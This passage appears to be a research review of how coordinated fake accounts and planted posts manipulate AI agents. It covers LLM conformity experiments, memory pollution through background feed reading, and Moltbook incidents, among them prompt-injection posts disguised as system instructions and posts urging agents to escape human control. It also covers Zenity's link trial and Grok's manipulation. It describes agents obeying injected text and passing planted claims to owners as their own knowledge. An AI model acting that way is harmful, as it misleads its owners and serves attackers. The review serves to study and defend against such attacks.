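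Even without an attacker, the feed affected the agents. Agents that read five of their peers' posts, ranked by likes, wrote slightly more similar posts than agents that saw only the topic, a difference of about 0.01 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The share of agents that stayed on the side opposite the one chosen for the attack also fell by 3.9 percentage points in the small models. It fell by 1.0 point in the larger models, but that result was inconclusive. Similar wording does not imply similar opinions, so these runs offer little evidence that an ordinary feed changes agents' opinions.

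### Several publishers repeating one source

*Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) fills part of the gap that Usman and Williamson left by showing one agent several apparent supporters at the same time. The experiment used an artificial office where agents prepared short briefs. An event brief gave an event's date, location and capacity, and a resource brief gave an item, its location and its quantity. All the agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

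The agent under test received three reports that made the same false claim, along with an assessment from a fact-checking colleague. In one condition, a single publisher had written three different reports. In another, the reports came from several publishers that all relied on one unsupported source. The agent could see where each report came from. Boots counted an error, called an unsupported verification, whenever the agent marked a claim as verified without having seen supporting evidence.

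The agent made this error in 45 of 60 cases (75.0%) with one publisher and in 47 of 60 (78.3%) with several. This difference was far from statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons in the study. Repeating one report verbatim three times also produced an error rate of 75.0%.

These results are less informative about apparent agreement than the number of cases suggests. The agent made the error in all 30 event briefs even with a single publisher, so adding publishers could not increase errors in that half of the test. The comparison therefore depends on the 30 resource briefs, where errors rose from 15 to 17. A test with so few cases could easily miss a moderate effect.

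The high error rate is still a finding in itself. The agent could do the task, since it reached a correct and properly supported decision in all 60 cases where the claims were true. But it also accepted false claims that had no support, and a single publisher was enough to cause this error.

Boots also tested whether a false claim spreads further when agents can publish reports for others to read. Thirty pairs of 12-agent networks worked on the same briefs, and only one network in each pair could publish. Violations, meaning unsupported verifications or requests for actions that nobody had authorised, appeared at 132 of 330 positions (40.0%) in each group, and the difference was zero in every pair.

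Publication added no measurable harm here, possibly because it gave the false claim no new route. Agents in both groups could still pass results on privately, and the claim spread that way. Still, 21 of the 90 reports that agents published contained false values marked as verified, and other agents could have used those values after the experiment ended. In related tests, Boots examined how well corrections and permission checks limit such damage.

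The publishers in this study were legitimate services that had relied on a bad source. The agents could see that the reports shared an origin, whereas fake accounts can hide their connections to each other. The small difference between one publisher and several may therefore underestimate the effect of concealed coordination. But the agents marked the claims as verified even though they could see that the claims lacked independent support, so many of them may have ignored the shared origin.

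### Conformity in language models

All these experiments build on a study of human conformity that the psychologist Solomon Asch published in 1956. Each participant said which of three lines matched another line in length, after hearing several other people answer. The others were working for Asch, and on most trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The task was easy, so when participants repeated the wrong answer, social pressure was the likely reason.

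Psychologists distinguish this pressure, called normative influence, from informational influence, in which people follow others because the others may know something. A language model's reasons for following others are harder to establish, but an agent on a feed can be misled if it treats agreement as evidence, whether or not it fears disapproval.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, adapted Asch's design to 11 models, using 3,299 multiple-choice questions that require reasoning. Each model first answered alone, then answered after six other agents. The researchers measured the conformity rate:

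conformity rate = questions right alone but wrong with the group / questions right alone

In some runs, the model also saw earlier rounds in which the other agents had been consistently right or consistently wrong. The table gives averages for the largest model in each of five families.

| Behaviour of the six other agents | Conformity rate |
|---|---|
| They give a wrong answer, with no earlier rounds | 23.5% |
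| They are right in earlier rounds, then wrong | 31.3% |
| They are wrong in earlier rounds, then right | 47.2% |

Models were more likely to accept a false answer when it came from agents with a good record. An operator might exploit this by having fake accounts post accurately before a campaign begins. In the last row, the other agents gave the right answer, but models often rejected it, apparently because the same agents had been wrong before. An operator might therefore be able to discredit a true claim by having unreliable accounts support it, although nobody has tested this on a feed.

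Larger models generally conformed less. When the group gave a wrong answer without any earlier rounds, the conformity rate was 95.3% for the Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters and 28.9% for the one with 72 billion. These models date from 2024 or earlier.

Unanimity sometimes had a large effect on conformity. Weng and colleagues kept the number of other agents at six but had some of them disagree with the rest. When the others had a bad record, reducing the majority from six to three lowered Llama 3 70B's conformity rate from 69.9% to 32.6%, and much of the drop came from the first dissenter. But when the others had a good record, a single dissenter raised Qwen2 72B's conformity rate from about 30% to 40%. One honest reply beneath a planted post might therefore help some agents but not others.

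Asking a model whether others had influenced its answer was not a reliable test. The researchers questioned two models about 514 answers in which the models had followed the group or been misled by it. Llama 3 70B acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases, while Qwen2 72B acknowledged it in only 7 of 260.

Current models still follow a group, but only towards some answers. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models had to choose the missing word in ten sentences like those that appeared in American college entrance tests. In one sentence, about the destruction of a rainforest, the missing word was an adjective.

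Each model answered the same question, choosing between two words, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often alone. The researchers measured how much more often the model chose that word after reading the others' answers. If a model picked it 20% of the time alone and 60% of the time afterwards, the shift was 40 percentage points.

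| Word chosen by the other participants | Average shift with ten participants |
|---|---|
| A word the model often gave without being shown any options | 49 points |
| A word it never gave, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| A word it never gave, with part of the same meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never gave, with a different meaning | 0 points |

One participant shifted the models 22 points towards words they already favoured. The shift grew with group size up to five participants, then hardly changed between five and ten. It also varied widely between models. With ten participants, it was 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

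Switching between two suitable adjectives is not much of a mistake, and following other people's usage may even be sensible. The models' near-total resistance to words with a different meaning is more relevant to false claims, and it is good news for owners of agents on current models. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou still suggest that someone might lead a model away from its own judgement through a series of small, plausible steps. The ranking attack that Xing and colleagues analysed works in a similar way, but neither study tested whether a model's answers can drift like this over many steps.

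The resistance found here seems hard to reconcile with the ten-agent chat, where many agents accepted a wrong birthplace or author. One difference is that each sentence in this experiment contained enough information to rule out an unsuitable word, while a question about a little-known painter gives agents nothing to check a claim against. The models here were also newer, and they read a short list of answers once instead of reading attackers' arguments over 16 rounds. No experiment has varied these conditions separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better models.

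### What additional accounts contribute

The experiments with more repetition found that several sources did better than one. Those that kept the amount of material equal did not.

| Experiment | One source | Several sources | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Believed but Not Said* | 44.8% gave the false answer | 60.5% with three attackers | Three times as many attacker messages |
| Rajasekaran and Vasileiou | Shift of 22 points | 49 points with ten participants | Ten times as many repetitions of the word |
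| Usman and Williamson | One account | +0.057 or −0.040 with four accounts | Four phrasings instead of one |
| Boots | 75.0% unsupported verification | 78.3% with several publishers | Same number of reports |

The simplest reading, though the evidence for it is thin, is that repetition causes most of the effect and the number of names attached to a claim adds little. This would make sense for a language model, which receives every post as text in one context and may give little weight to who wrote each one. The two experiments that matched exposure used small models, and each could have missed an effect of agreement. In one, the supporters never appeared together, and in the other, the error rate was already so high that half the cases could not get worse.

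Tripling the number of messages produced a modest gain in the ten-agent chat. If each attacker had an independent 44.8% chance of convincing each benign agent, three attackers would convince 83% of them (1 − 0.552<sup>3</sup>), but the actual figure was 60.5%. Agents that one attacker had failed to convince were probably more resistant to further messages.

To separate the effect of apparent agreement from that of repetition, an experiment would show an agent the same claim three times in one feed, either from one account or from three that seem unconnected. It would use identical wording in both cases and a claim that the agent accepts only some of the time. It would also need a current model, since the conformity tests found large differences between models.

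Even if such a test gave a firm result, an operator would still have several reasons to use many accounts, the most obvious being reach. Additional accounts normally bring extra readers, an advantage that matched exposure removes. In the simulations by He and colleagues, reach made a large difference even with a single fake account.

Usman and Williamson also guaranteed every attacker post a place in the feed, so fake likes could not have improved its position the way they might on a real platform. None of these experiments tested falsified like counts.

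The four accounts in that experiment also did not use different arguments. A real operator could have one account describe a personal experience, another cite a statistic and a third answer objections. Such accounts might persuade an agent that ignored four versions of the same reasoning. But the effect would then come from the additional arguments, and one account posting all of them might work just as well if the source made no difference to the agent.

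### Agents with tools and memory

None of the experiments above closely reproduces the conditions in which a personal agent works. A direct test would give one agent, running on a current frontier model, its usual tools and a feed seeded with coordinated fake accounts, then compare it with an agent that sees the same claims from a single account. No published experiment seems to do all of this.

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* reports the closest controlled experiment to this kind of manipulation. The researchers built MissClaw, a closed copy of Moltbook, and let OpenClaw agents read misleading posts there during their background heartbeats. They later gave the agents tasks in software security, finance and academic referencing, and checked whether the false information had affected the results.

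Perceived consensus had the strongest effect of the social cues tested, misleading agents in up to 61% of cases within the same session. When agents did a routine save, the false information entered long-term memory in up to 91% of cases, and it affected behaviour in a new session in up to 76%. These are the highest rates from different parts of the study, so they cannot be multiplied or read as averages. Some influence remained when the researchers mixed the misleading posts with ordinary ones and let OpenClaw trim its context as usual.

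These findings suggest that apparent agreement matters, at least more than the other cues in that study. They do not contradict the results of Usman and Williamson, who tested whether four accounts do better than one when readers see the same number of posts either way. A single account can suggest consensus through its wording, as in some of the posts Xing and colleagues planted.

An agent's memory can also make opinion look more uniform than it was on the platform. In a preliminary test in *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), an agent summarised real Reddit comments, kept the summary in its memory and then answered a question on the same topic. Without any comments in memory, 45.0% of its answers showed the bias the researchers were looking for. The share rose to 55.0% with a summary of all the comments and to 73.3% with a summary of only the biased ones. None of the comments had been planted, and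 the largest increase came from leaving out the people who disagreed. An operator could attempt the same thing by burying dissenting replies under others.

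## Fake accounts observed on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

Moltbook let researchers observe coordinated accounts on a live platform with many AI agents. It opened in late January 2026 as a site modelled on Reddit, where agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts while people watch. Anyone could download the public posts and comments, and several teams collected hundreds of thousands of them within weeks.

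### How the platform worked

An owner joined by giving Moltbook's instruction file to an agent, usually one running on OpenClaw. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) reports that the agent registered with a single request to the server, and the owner then confirmed the account by email and with a post on X. After that, the heartbeat brought the agent back at a set interval, which Moltbook cut from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February.

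Agents could upvote or downvote posts and comments. Votes earned the author points called karma, and feeds ranked posts by score. But the votes carried little information. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. More than half of the posts (53.9%) and nearly all of the comments (97.3%) had no upvotes, and a post's length was almost unrelated to its votes. The account with the most karma, about 235,000 points, had published four posts.

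Agents mostly responded to new posts, so an operator did not need upvotes to get a post read. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that 85.9% of first contacts between two agents began with a comment on a post that had fewer than ten upvotes, and only 0.5% began with a comment on a trending post.

Matt Schlicht created Moltbook. The platform was still running in April 2026, when Zerhoudi and colleagues wrote about it and mentioned interest from Meta. None of the studies described here establishes who owns it now or whether it was still running late in 2026.

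### How many participants there were

Moltbook advertised about 1.5 million agents. According to Li, researchers at the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone and counted roughly 17,000 human accounts behind those agents, an average of 88 agents per person. The site did not limit how fast one person could register more. The news site 404 Media found that the same security hole let people post as any agent.

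Most of the 1.5 million agents did not appear in the feed. Li's two-week collection contains 55,932 accounts that posted or commented. The Wiz figures therefore show that the advertised population was greatly inflated, but not what share of the accounts an agent encountered were fake.

Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms, because nearly every one of the 106,916 X accounts they found linked to agent profiles was linked to only one agent. This assumes that each X account belongs to a different person, which is the assumption that a Sybil attack exploits. The typical X account in their data had no followers, and 71.1% had neither a picture nor a description. As the NATO centre's purchases showed, an operator could cheaply buy a separate X account for every agent.

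### The timing study

Li tried to separate agents that posted by themselves from agents whose owners told them what to post and when. The idea was that a heartbeat produces evenly spaced posts, while a person prompts an agent at odd moments. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation of the time between an agent's posts:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals / average interval

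An agent that posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.18. One that posts three times within an hour and then waits 11 hours scores well above 1. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

The dataset contained 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments, but only 9,838 agents had posted at least five times, the minimum needed for a score. Of these, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. The other 82% of accounts had too few posts to be classified.

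Li also traced six themes that made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and a lobster religion called Crustafarianism. None began with an account classed as autonomous, and three began with accounts classed as human-influenced. An agent reading the site could therefore have believed that ideas planted by a few people were the spontaneous views of other agents.

These results depend on the link between regular posting and autonomy, which is weak partly because an agent doesn't have to post at every heartbeat. If it decides independently each time and posts with probability p, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − p), so it would have to post at more than three quarters of its heartbeats to score below 0.5. An agent that posted at one heartbeat in five would score 0.89 and be placed in the unclear group even if no human was involved.

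Moltbook also changed the heartbeat on 5 February, in the middle of the two weeks Li studied. An agent that posted every four hours for four days and then every half hour for five days would score about 1.2, so Li's method would class it as human-influenced even though it had followed Moltbook's instructions exactly.

Scripts can also post at irregular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting at the end of their study, counting posts and comments. All but one were irregular, typically acting in rapid bursts with long pauses. One agent had a median interval of 0.012 seconds between actions, which no person could produce by hand. Zerhoudi and colleagues took the irregularity as a sign of automation, whereas Li took it as a sign of a human.

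### The shutdown as a test

Li had no list of agents known to be autonomous or human-prompted, and the scores did not correlate with promotional language or with the owners' X profiles. The main check therefore relied on a shutdown outside Li's control. After the Wiz discovery, Moltbook went offline and cancelled every agent's login credentials, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected agents with attentive owners to return first. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

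The paper contradicts itself on this point. Elsewhere it reports a high share of autonomous agents from 3 to 6 February and explains that heartbeat-driven agents came back before human operators because they needed no manual reconnection. Both measurements could be right because they cover different time windows, but the two explanations are incompatible. If every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, an early return shows that the owner was paying attention but is weak evidence of who chose the posts.

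The dates of the shutdown are also uncertain. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the times given for its start and end, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are about 68 hours apart. Other records show activity during that period. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike on 2 February, and 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) lists posts from the evening of 31 January, more than three hours after the supposed start.

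The 54.8% figure is therefore best read as the share of frequent posters with irregular timing, not as an estimate of fake accounts. An agent whose honest owner sometimes asks it to post would count as human-influenced, while 100 accounts run by one operator on a strict timer would count as 100 autonomous agents.

### Four accounts and a third of the comments

Li's evidence of coordination is stronger because it doesn't depend on that classification. Four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments in the analysis, or 32.4%. Of their comments with a readable date, 99.8% were posted on 5 February. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The accounts concentrated on new posts with few votes, where an early comment is easy to see.

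The same four accounts wrote 28% of the 345,580 comments in a separate collection used in *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026). Both collections were incomplete. Li puts the platform's total at 3.86 million comments over the two weeks, so if Li collected every comment the four accounts wrote, their share of all comments was only 3.4%.

Short gaps alone would not prove that one operator ran all four accounts. Moltbook had many automated commenters, and Zhang and colleagues found that the median post got its first comment within 16 seconds. Two unrelated programs watching for new posts could easily comment 12 seconds apart. The shared burst on one day is harder to explain by chance. So is the fact that accounts in this group wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts that Zhang and colleagues list for the first nine days, all three urging agents to free themselves from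 human control.

The comments were less similar to one another than an ordinary account's comments are, so a reader looking for copied text would have missed the group. Li suggests that the operator used many different prompts, or that there was more than one operator.

The group's share of comments then fell from 32.1% to 0.5%. Li attributes this in one place to action by the platform, but part of the drop may come from a change in how the comments were collected. After 5 February, Li stopped collecting every comment that could be found and concentrated on posts with at least 20 comments, whereas the four accounts had favoured new posts that few others had noticed.

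The high scores of their posts also raise the average for posts containing attacks. Zhang and colleagues report that such posts scored six times as high as other posts on average (309 against 51), and conclude that the ranking system amplified attacks. But the detector found only 15,915 attacks in posts and comments together, so at an average of 309, attack posts received at most about 4.9 million points. The top four posts received 2.77 million of those points, more than half.

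The votes behind these scores were probably not genuine. One agent had published a way to cast many votes at once by exploiting a flaw in the voting system. No post in the data Zerhoudi and colleagues later collected had more than 7,858 upvotes, so Moltbook had apparently removed the inflated scores or the posts. Until then, the scores would have misled any agent that took them as a measure of approval.

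### Puppet clusters and the CLAW campaign

Zhang and colleagues also searched for puppet clusters, groups of agents that one owner runs as if they were separate. Of 27,269 agents, 3,734 (13.7%) showed at least one of four signals.

| Signal | What Zhang and colleagues found | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text under different names | 4,300 repeated texts, posted 20,211 times | Agents using the same template |
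| Names that differ only by a number | 301 groups, the largest with 141 names | An owner openly running several agents |
| Activity in the same ten-minute periods | 160 pairs of agents | Agents on the same schedule |
| Comments on their own posts | 1,183 agents | Ordinary conversation |

The last signal is not evidence of shared ownership. Excluding it would leave at least 2,551 agents (9.4%), depending on how many of the 1,183 agents that showed it also showed another signal. Only 20 agents showed three or more signals. The estimate could also be too low, because it would miss an operator who varied the names, wording and schedule.

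The largest operation Zhang and colleagues identified involved a cryptocurrency token called CLAW. Agents minted the token, or claimed new units of it, by posting a short line of code. The same line appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. The researchers treat these posts as one coordinated operation, and some of the accounts belonged to suspected puppet clusters. But anyone who wanted the token had to post code in the required format, so unrelated speculators would also have produced identical posts.

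Minting crowded out other content, whoever was behind it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 64.1% of the posts in the main community, m/general, were automated minting. An agent that checked m/general for news or opinions would have had to look for them among lines of code, even though the minting was not an attempt to persuade agents.

### The bursts of 31 January

10a Labs, a security company, found two campaigns from 31 January, both run through the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman. The first consisted of 5,295 copies of a slogan that offered to trade karma. The accounts posted 4,999 of these in one minute, almost as many posts as Moltbook averaged in three hours that day. An agent that opened the newest posts just afterwards would have seen little besides the slogan.

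The second campaign, with 1,884 posts, used prompt injection. Its posts contained text disguised as system instructions, which told agents to upvote and follow. If agents had obeyed, the operator would have gained votes from genuine accounts, which a search for fake accounts could not catch.

10a Labs thinks one operator probably controlled both accounts. Until early February, Moltbook did not require agents to solve a puzzle before posting, so two accounts were enough to flood the site. The campaigns show how easily an operator could dominate what agents see, but two accounts repeating one slogan do little to suggest that many agents agree.

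The bursts made up about 3% of the 228,684 posts that 10a Labs collected. A language model classified 18.28% of all the posts as harmful, mostly for manipulative rhetoric, a category that 10a Labs warns may be too broad. The narrower category of malicious posts, such as scams and attempts to steal passwords, made up 1.48%, and a security specialist reviewed those posts by hand.

Political propaganda was similarly concentrated among a few accounts. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) classed about 1% of 673,127 posts as political propaganda, and ten agents wrote 24% of it. Of the 347 agents that posted propaganda at least twice and kept to one community, only 71 mostly restated the same message.

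### Did coordinated posts get more attention?

*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) presents a dataset of who posted, commented and voted on what, and when, covering 11,874 agents and 57,465 posts between 28 January and 26 February. It also includes 31 snapshots of Moltbook's feeds, taken about twice a day, which show some of the posts that were visible at the time.

The researchers defined a coordinated episode as five or more agents commenting or voting on the same post within ten minutes. They found 5,479 such episodes, which lasted four minutes on average and involved about nine agents. Compared with other posts from the same community and about the same time, coordinated posts received 506% more comments and votes in their first five days and appeared 243% more often in the snapshots.

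The first of these figures partly follows from the definition, because the comments and votes that make a post count as coordinated also count towards its engagement. If an ordinary post gets two reactions in five days, a post that gets nine in its first few minutes and none afterwards has 350% more.

The snapshots are a better test because the burst itself does not add to the count, but they leave cause and effect uncertain. A burst of votes may lift a post in the feed, but a post near the top also attracts more agents, and a good post may rise and attract agents without any coordination. On a platform where thousands of agents checked for new posts automatically, five could easily reach the same post by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the results as associations and say that coordination need not be malicious.

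The size of the effect also depends on the group size and time window used in the definition. The researchers tried six combinations, and the one they chose as standard gave the largest increases. The others gave increases of 352% to 487% in early engagement and 102% to 185% in appearances in the snapshots. Moltbook's creator had linked 2,328 agents to his own X account for maintenance and testing. Without this activity, the standard definition gave increases of 365% in early engagement and 105% in appearances.

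Coordinated posts were still ahead in every version. This result fits the idea that a group of accounts can gain extra exposure, as bots did in the Capture the Narrative competition, but it can't show how much of the exposure the group caused.

### Signs of resistance

Zhang and colleagues found that posts with cryptocurrency keywords scored 64% lower on average than other posts (34.3 against 96.3), and that the CLAW minting posts averaged only 1.3 points. They interpret these low scores as some resistance from the community.

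The evidence is weaker than it looks. The keywords included "molt", so the group included many posts that only mentioned the platform. If the four posts with inflated scores fell in the other group, they alone raised its average by about 45 points. A score of 1.3 was not unusual on a site where most posts had no upvotes. Agents almost never downvoted, so a low score may only mean that nobody reacted.

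Zhang and colleagues classed 7.5% of the replies to attack posts as defensive, such as warnings, and 4.9% as compliant. Another 17% discussed the post as an interesting idea. In the study by Jose and colleagues, 69% of the comments under political propaganda were neither political nor propaganda. Only 6.6% were political propaganda, but this was three times the share under ordinary posts.

Most interaction was also shallow. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts and that in 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply. An automatic classifier detected no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and the posts they answered. An operator who relied on long conversations, as the simulated fraudsters did, would have had few chances to hold them on Moltbook.

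Li suggests that manipulation may limit itself because human influence fades as agents reply to one another. As evidence, Li reports that in threads started by human-influenced accounts, the text shrank from 119 words in the opening post to 16 words two replies down. But a short reply can repeat a false claim as well as a long one, so reply length does not measure influence.

An agent's silence about a planted claim does not prove that the agent rejected it either. Like the agents in the ten-agent chat, an agent on Moltbook could accept the claim without endorsing it in public, and none of these datasets would show it.

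### What the agents did because of it

The studies give good evidence that agents on Moltbook encountered coordinated and inauthentic content in ordinary use, but much less evidence about whether it changed what any agent believed or did. Researchers could see what accounts published, but not which posts an agent had read, what it would have answered in private or what it did with its other tools. They also had no comparable group of agents that had not seen the same posts. 10a Labs says it did not try to measure whether exposure had compromised agents or changed their behaviour.

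Even a compliant reply doesn't prove that an agent acted on a post, because the reply might come from another of the operator's accounts or from an agent that agreed and then did nothing. A field trial such as the one by the security company Zenity can provide better evidence, because the researchers know which posts they planted.

The clearest sign that text on the site changed agents' behaviour comes from Moltbook's own instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the number of posts fell by 48% within days when the platform rewrote its heartbeat checklist around 1 March. General advice in Moltbook's other files, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until the platform made it a step in that checklist. But owners had told their agents to follow the checklist, so the result does not show how much the agents would have trusted a stranger's post.

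## Trials and incidents involving live agents

In February 2026, the security company Zenity measured how agents on Moltbook reacted to posts by planting posts that linked to a harmless page it controlled and counting the visits. In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries, according to Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*.

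Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it benefits when agents look vulnerable. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* gives the same figures, but it summarises Zenity's account without independently checking it.

### How Zenity reached the agents

The main difficulty was getting a post seen. Some posts had stayed at the top of Moltbook's Hot feed for more than 17 days, and Zenity estimated that a new post would need about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute to join them. The researchers therefore relied on the feed of new posts, where cryptocurrency spam quickly pushed other posts out of view. They estimated that a post stayed visible there for five to ten minutes, or less than one minute at the worst times. An agent that checked every 30 minutes had at best a one in three chance of seeing it.

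Moltbook also limited each account to one post every two hours on its first day and one every 30 minutes after that. One account could therefore keep a post in view for between a sixth and a third of the time, and three to six accounts posting in turn could have kept one in view all the time.

Zenity probably used at least 14 accounts. It does not state the total, but 14 of the 35 upvotes on one planted post came from its own accounts. A program controlled the accounts centrally, publishing posts and coordinating upvotes. It also varied the wording, because Moltbook suspended accounts that repeated a post, for 24 hours the first time and a week the next.

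Zenity used the accounts to publish more posts and give them some early votes. The researchers did not run a comparison with a single account or with posts their accounts hadn't voted on, so the trial doesn't show whether apparent popularity persuaded any agent to open the link.

### What the laboratory tests found

Zenity's researchers worded the posts partly based on tests with their own agents, which ran on several models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. They saved copies of Moltbook's list of new posts, replaced one post with a test post and had the agents read the altered list. The agents could ignore the test post, upvote it, comment on it or open its link.

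The agents largely ignored simple prompt injections. They skipped posts that looked like spam or pushed for engagement, and sometimes downvoted them. Posts in languages other than English did much worse. Stories, open questions and discussions of how agents are set up got more reactions. Zenity does not report success rates, the number of runs or results by model, so the tests do not show which model resisted best.

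The live campaign therefore fell between persuasion and prompt injection. The posts gave agents a reason to visit a page, and many did. Opening a web page is ordinary for an agent with a browsing tool, and it doesn't show that the agent believed the post or would have done something riskier. Zenity argues that the same posts could have carried far more harmful instructions. That is possible, but the live trial did not test it, and the laboratory agents ignored simple injections, which suggests that many agents might have refused.

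### What the thousand endpoints were

Zenity reports more than 1,000 "agent endpoints", each a unique IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) from which the link was opened. Agents on the same network can share an address, and one agent can have several if its connection changes. Zenity says it counted only agents, but it does not explain how it excluded people and search engine crawlers.

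Zenity's own figures also differ. Its commercial site gives over 900 endpoints and 1,400 requests for what appears to be the same campaign, while the original report gives over 1,000 endpoints in its summary and "hundreds" of active agents in its conclusion. The smaller figures may come from an earlier count. Almost half of the addresses (468) were in the United States, followed by 72 in Germany and 33 in the United Kingdom.

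Zenity could not count the agents that read a post without following the link, so the trial's success rate is unknown. Even if some of the visitors were people or crawlers, the trial is still the best evidence that posts from a group of fake accounts made real agents act.

### From a background visit to the agent's memory

An OpenClaw agent can retain a claim it reads in a feed because its background heartbeat shares a session with the owner's conversation. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* tested this on a closed copy of Moltbook.

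The researchers ran five OpenClaw agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The agents had the same tools and differed only in personality, which was bold, cheerful, curious, wise or skeptical. Nine planted posts covered three subjects:

- Three posts recommended versions of real software packages that had known security holes.
- Three promoted invented financial services with a hidden flaw over safer alternatives.
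- Three cited academic papers that do not exist.

After the background visit, the researchers gave each agent a task on the same subject. Another copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the agent had been misled, and the researchers checked a sample of its verdicts by hand.

In the first study, agents received the task immediately, in the same session. The researchers varied the comments beneath the post and whether its author was a community moderator or an ordinary account. Agents did worst when a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it. Much of the effect remained when the author was an ordinary account, but it fell sharply when at least one comment expressed doubt.

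The study's evidence that perceived consensus mattered most comes from comparing unanimous comments with comments that include some doubt, so it doesn't show how many supporting accounts an operator would need. It does suggest that one honest objection can help. The bold agent was misled most often, in 61% of cases, compared with 17% for the skeptical agent and an average of 47% across all five agents.

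The later studies tested whether a claim carried over into a new session. In one study, the heartbeat sent the agent straight to the planted post, while in the other the agent browsed a community where one post in 20 was planted. After the visit and some unrelated tasks, the researchers asked the agent to save what it had learned, with requests ranging from a passing hint to an explicit instruction to review the whole session. They then started a new session and gave the agent its task.

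| Request to save | Sent to the post: claim saved | Sent to the post: misled later | One post in 20: claim saved | One post in 20: misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Instruction to review the session | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

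These figures are for agents without web search. They are consistent with 45 runs per cell, one for each combination of nine posts and five agents, so 17.8% would be eight runs.

The best-known rates, 91% and 76%, therefore apply to an agent that went straight to the planted post and then received the most explicit request to save. With a casual hint and an ordinary mix of posts, the claim later misled the agent in only two of 45 runs. An operator with many accounts could plant more than one in every 20 posts, but the researchers did not test intermediate shares.

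In the first row, which serves as a control, agents that had saved nothing never made the planted mistake in a new session. This result may understate the risk in real use. Depending on its settings, OpenClaw can also save material automatically before it condenses a long conversation, and the test sessions may have been too short for this to matter.

Once the agent has saved a claim in its notes, it may lose track of the source. The researchers call this "source laundering". The agent can later present a stranger's recommendation to the owner as its own knowledge. If the agent had found the same claim through a search the owner requested, it would probably have shown a link that the owner could inspect.

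### Grok and Tay

The best-known failures of AI accounts on social networks involved real users. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI, which makes Grok, said an update that ran for 16 hours had made it "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones (KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). The company blamed code outside the language model and said it had removed that code.

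In a more detailed part of the statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI blamed several lines in Grok's instructions after experimenting with them. One told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which led it to follow earlier posts in the thread, even hateful ones. Another told it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Users' posts therefore explain only part of what happened, because xAI's instructions also contributed.

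Users also influenced Grok through direct questions. CBS News describes an exchange in which Grok named Hitler as the person best suited to deal with what it called anti-white hate. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote the next day that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", according to PolitiFact.

The company blamed existing posts and its own instructions, not fake accounts. But if a chatbot takes its tone from the posts above its reply, fake accounts could influence it too, because a thread is short enough that an operator with a handful of accounts could write most of those posts. Nobody has shown that this happened to Grok.

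Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, before today's language models existed, is an earlier example of coordination. Microsoft withdrew it after it began posting offensive messages. Peter Lee of Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" in Tay's first 24 hours and admitted that the company had overlooked the weakness they exploited. PCWorld notes that Lee did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had told Tay to repeat phrases, which it then added to its vocabulary.

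Lee referred to people and did not mention fake accounts. The Tay case therefore shows that a coordinated group can corrupt a chatbot that learns from its users, but not that one person with many accounts has done so. If a chatbot weighs each message separately, one person with many accounts may have much the same effect as a group.

### Ratings of AI-written fact-checks

AI agents also write for Community Notes, X's system for attaching fact-checks to misleading posts. Human contributors rate each note, and their ratings determine whether the public sees it. There seems to be no documented case of anyone manipulating the ratings of AI-written notes, but there is good evidence that the rating system can be manipulated.

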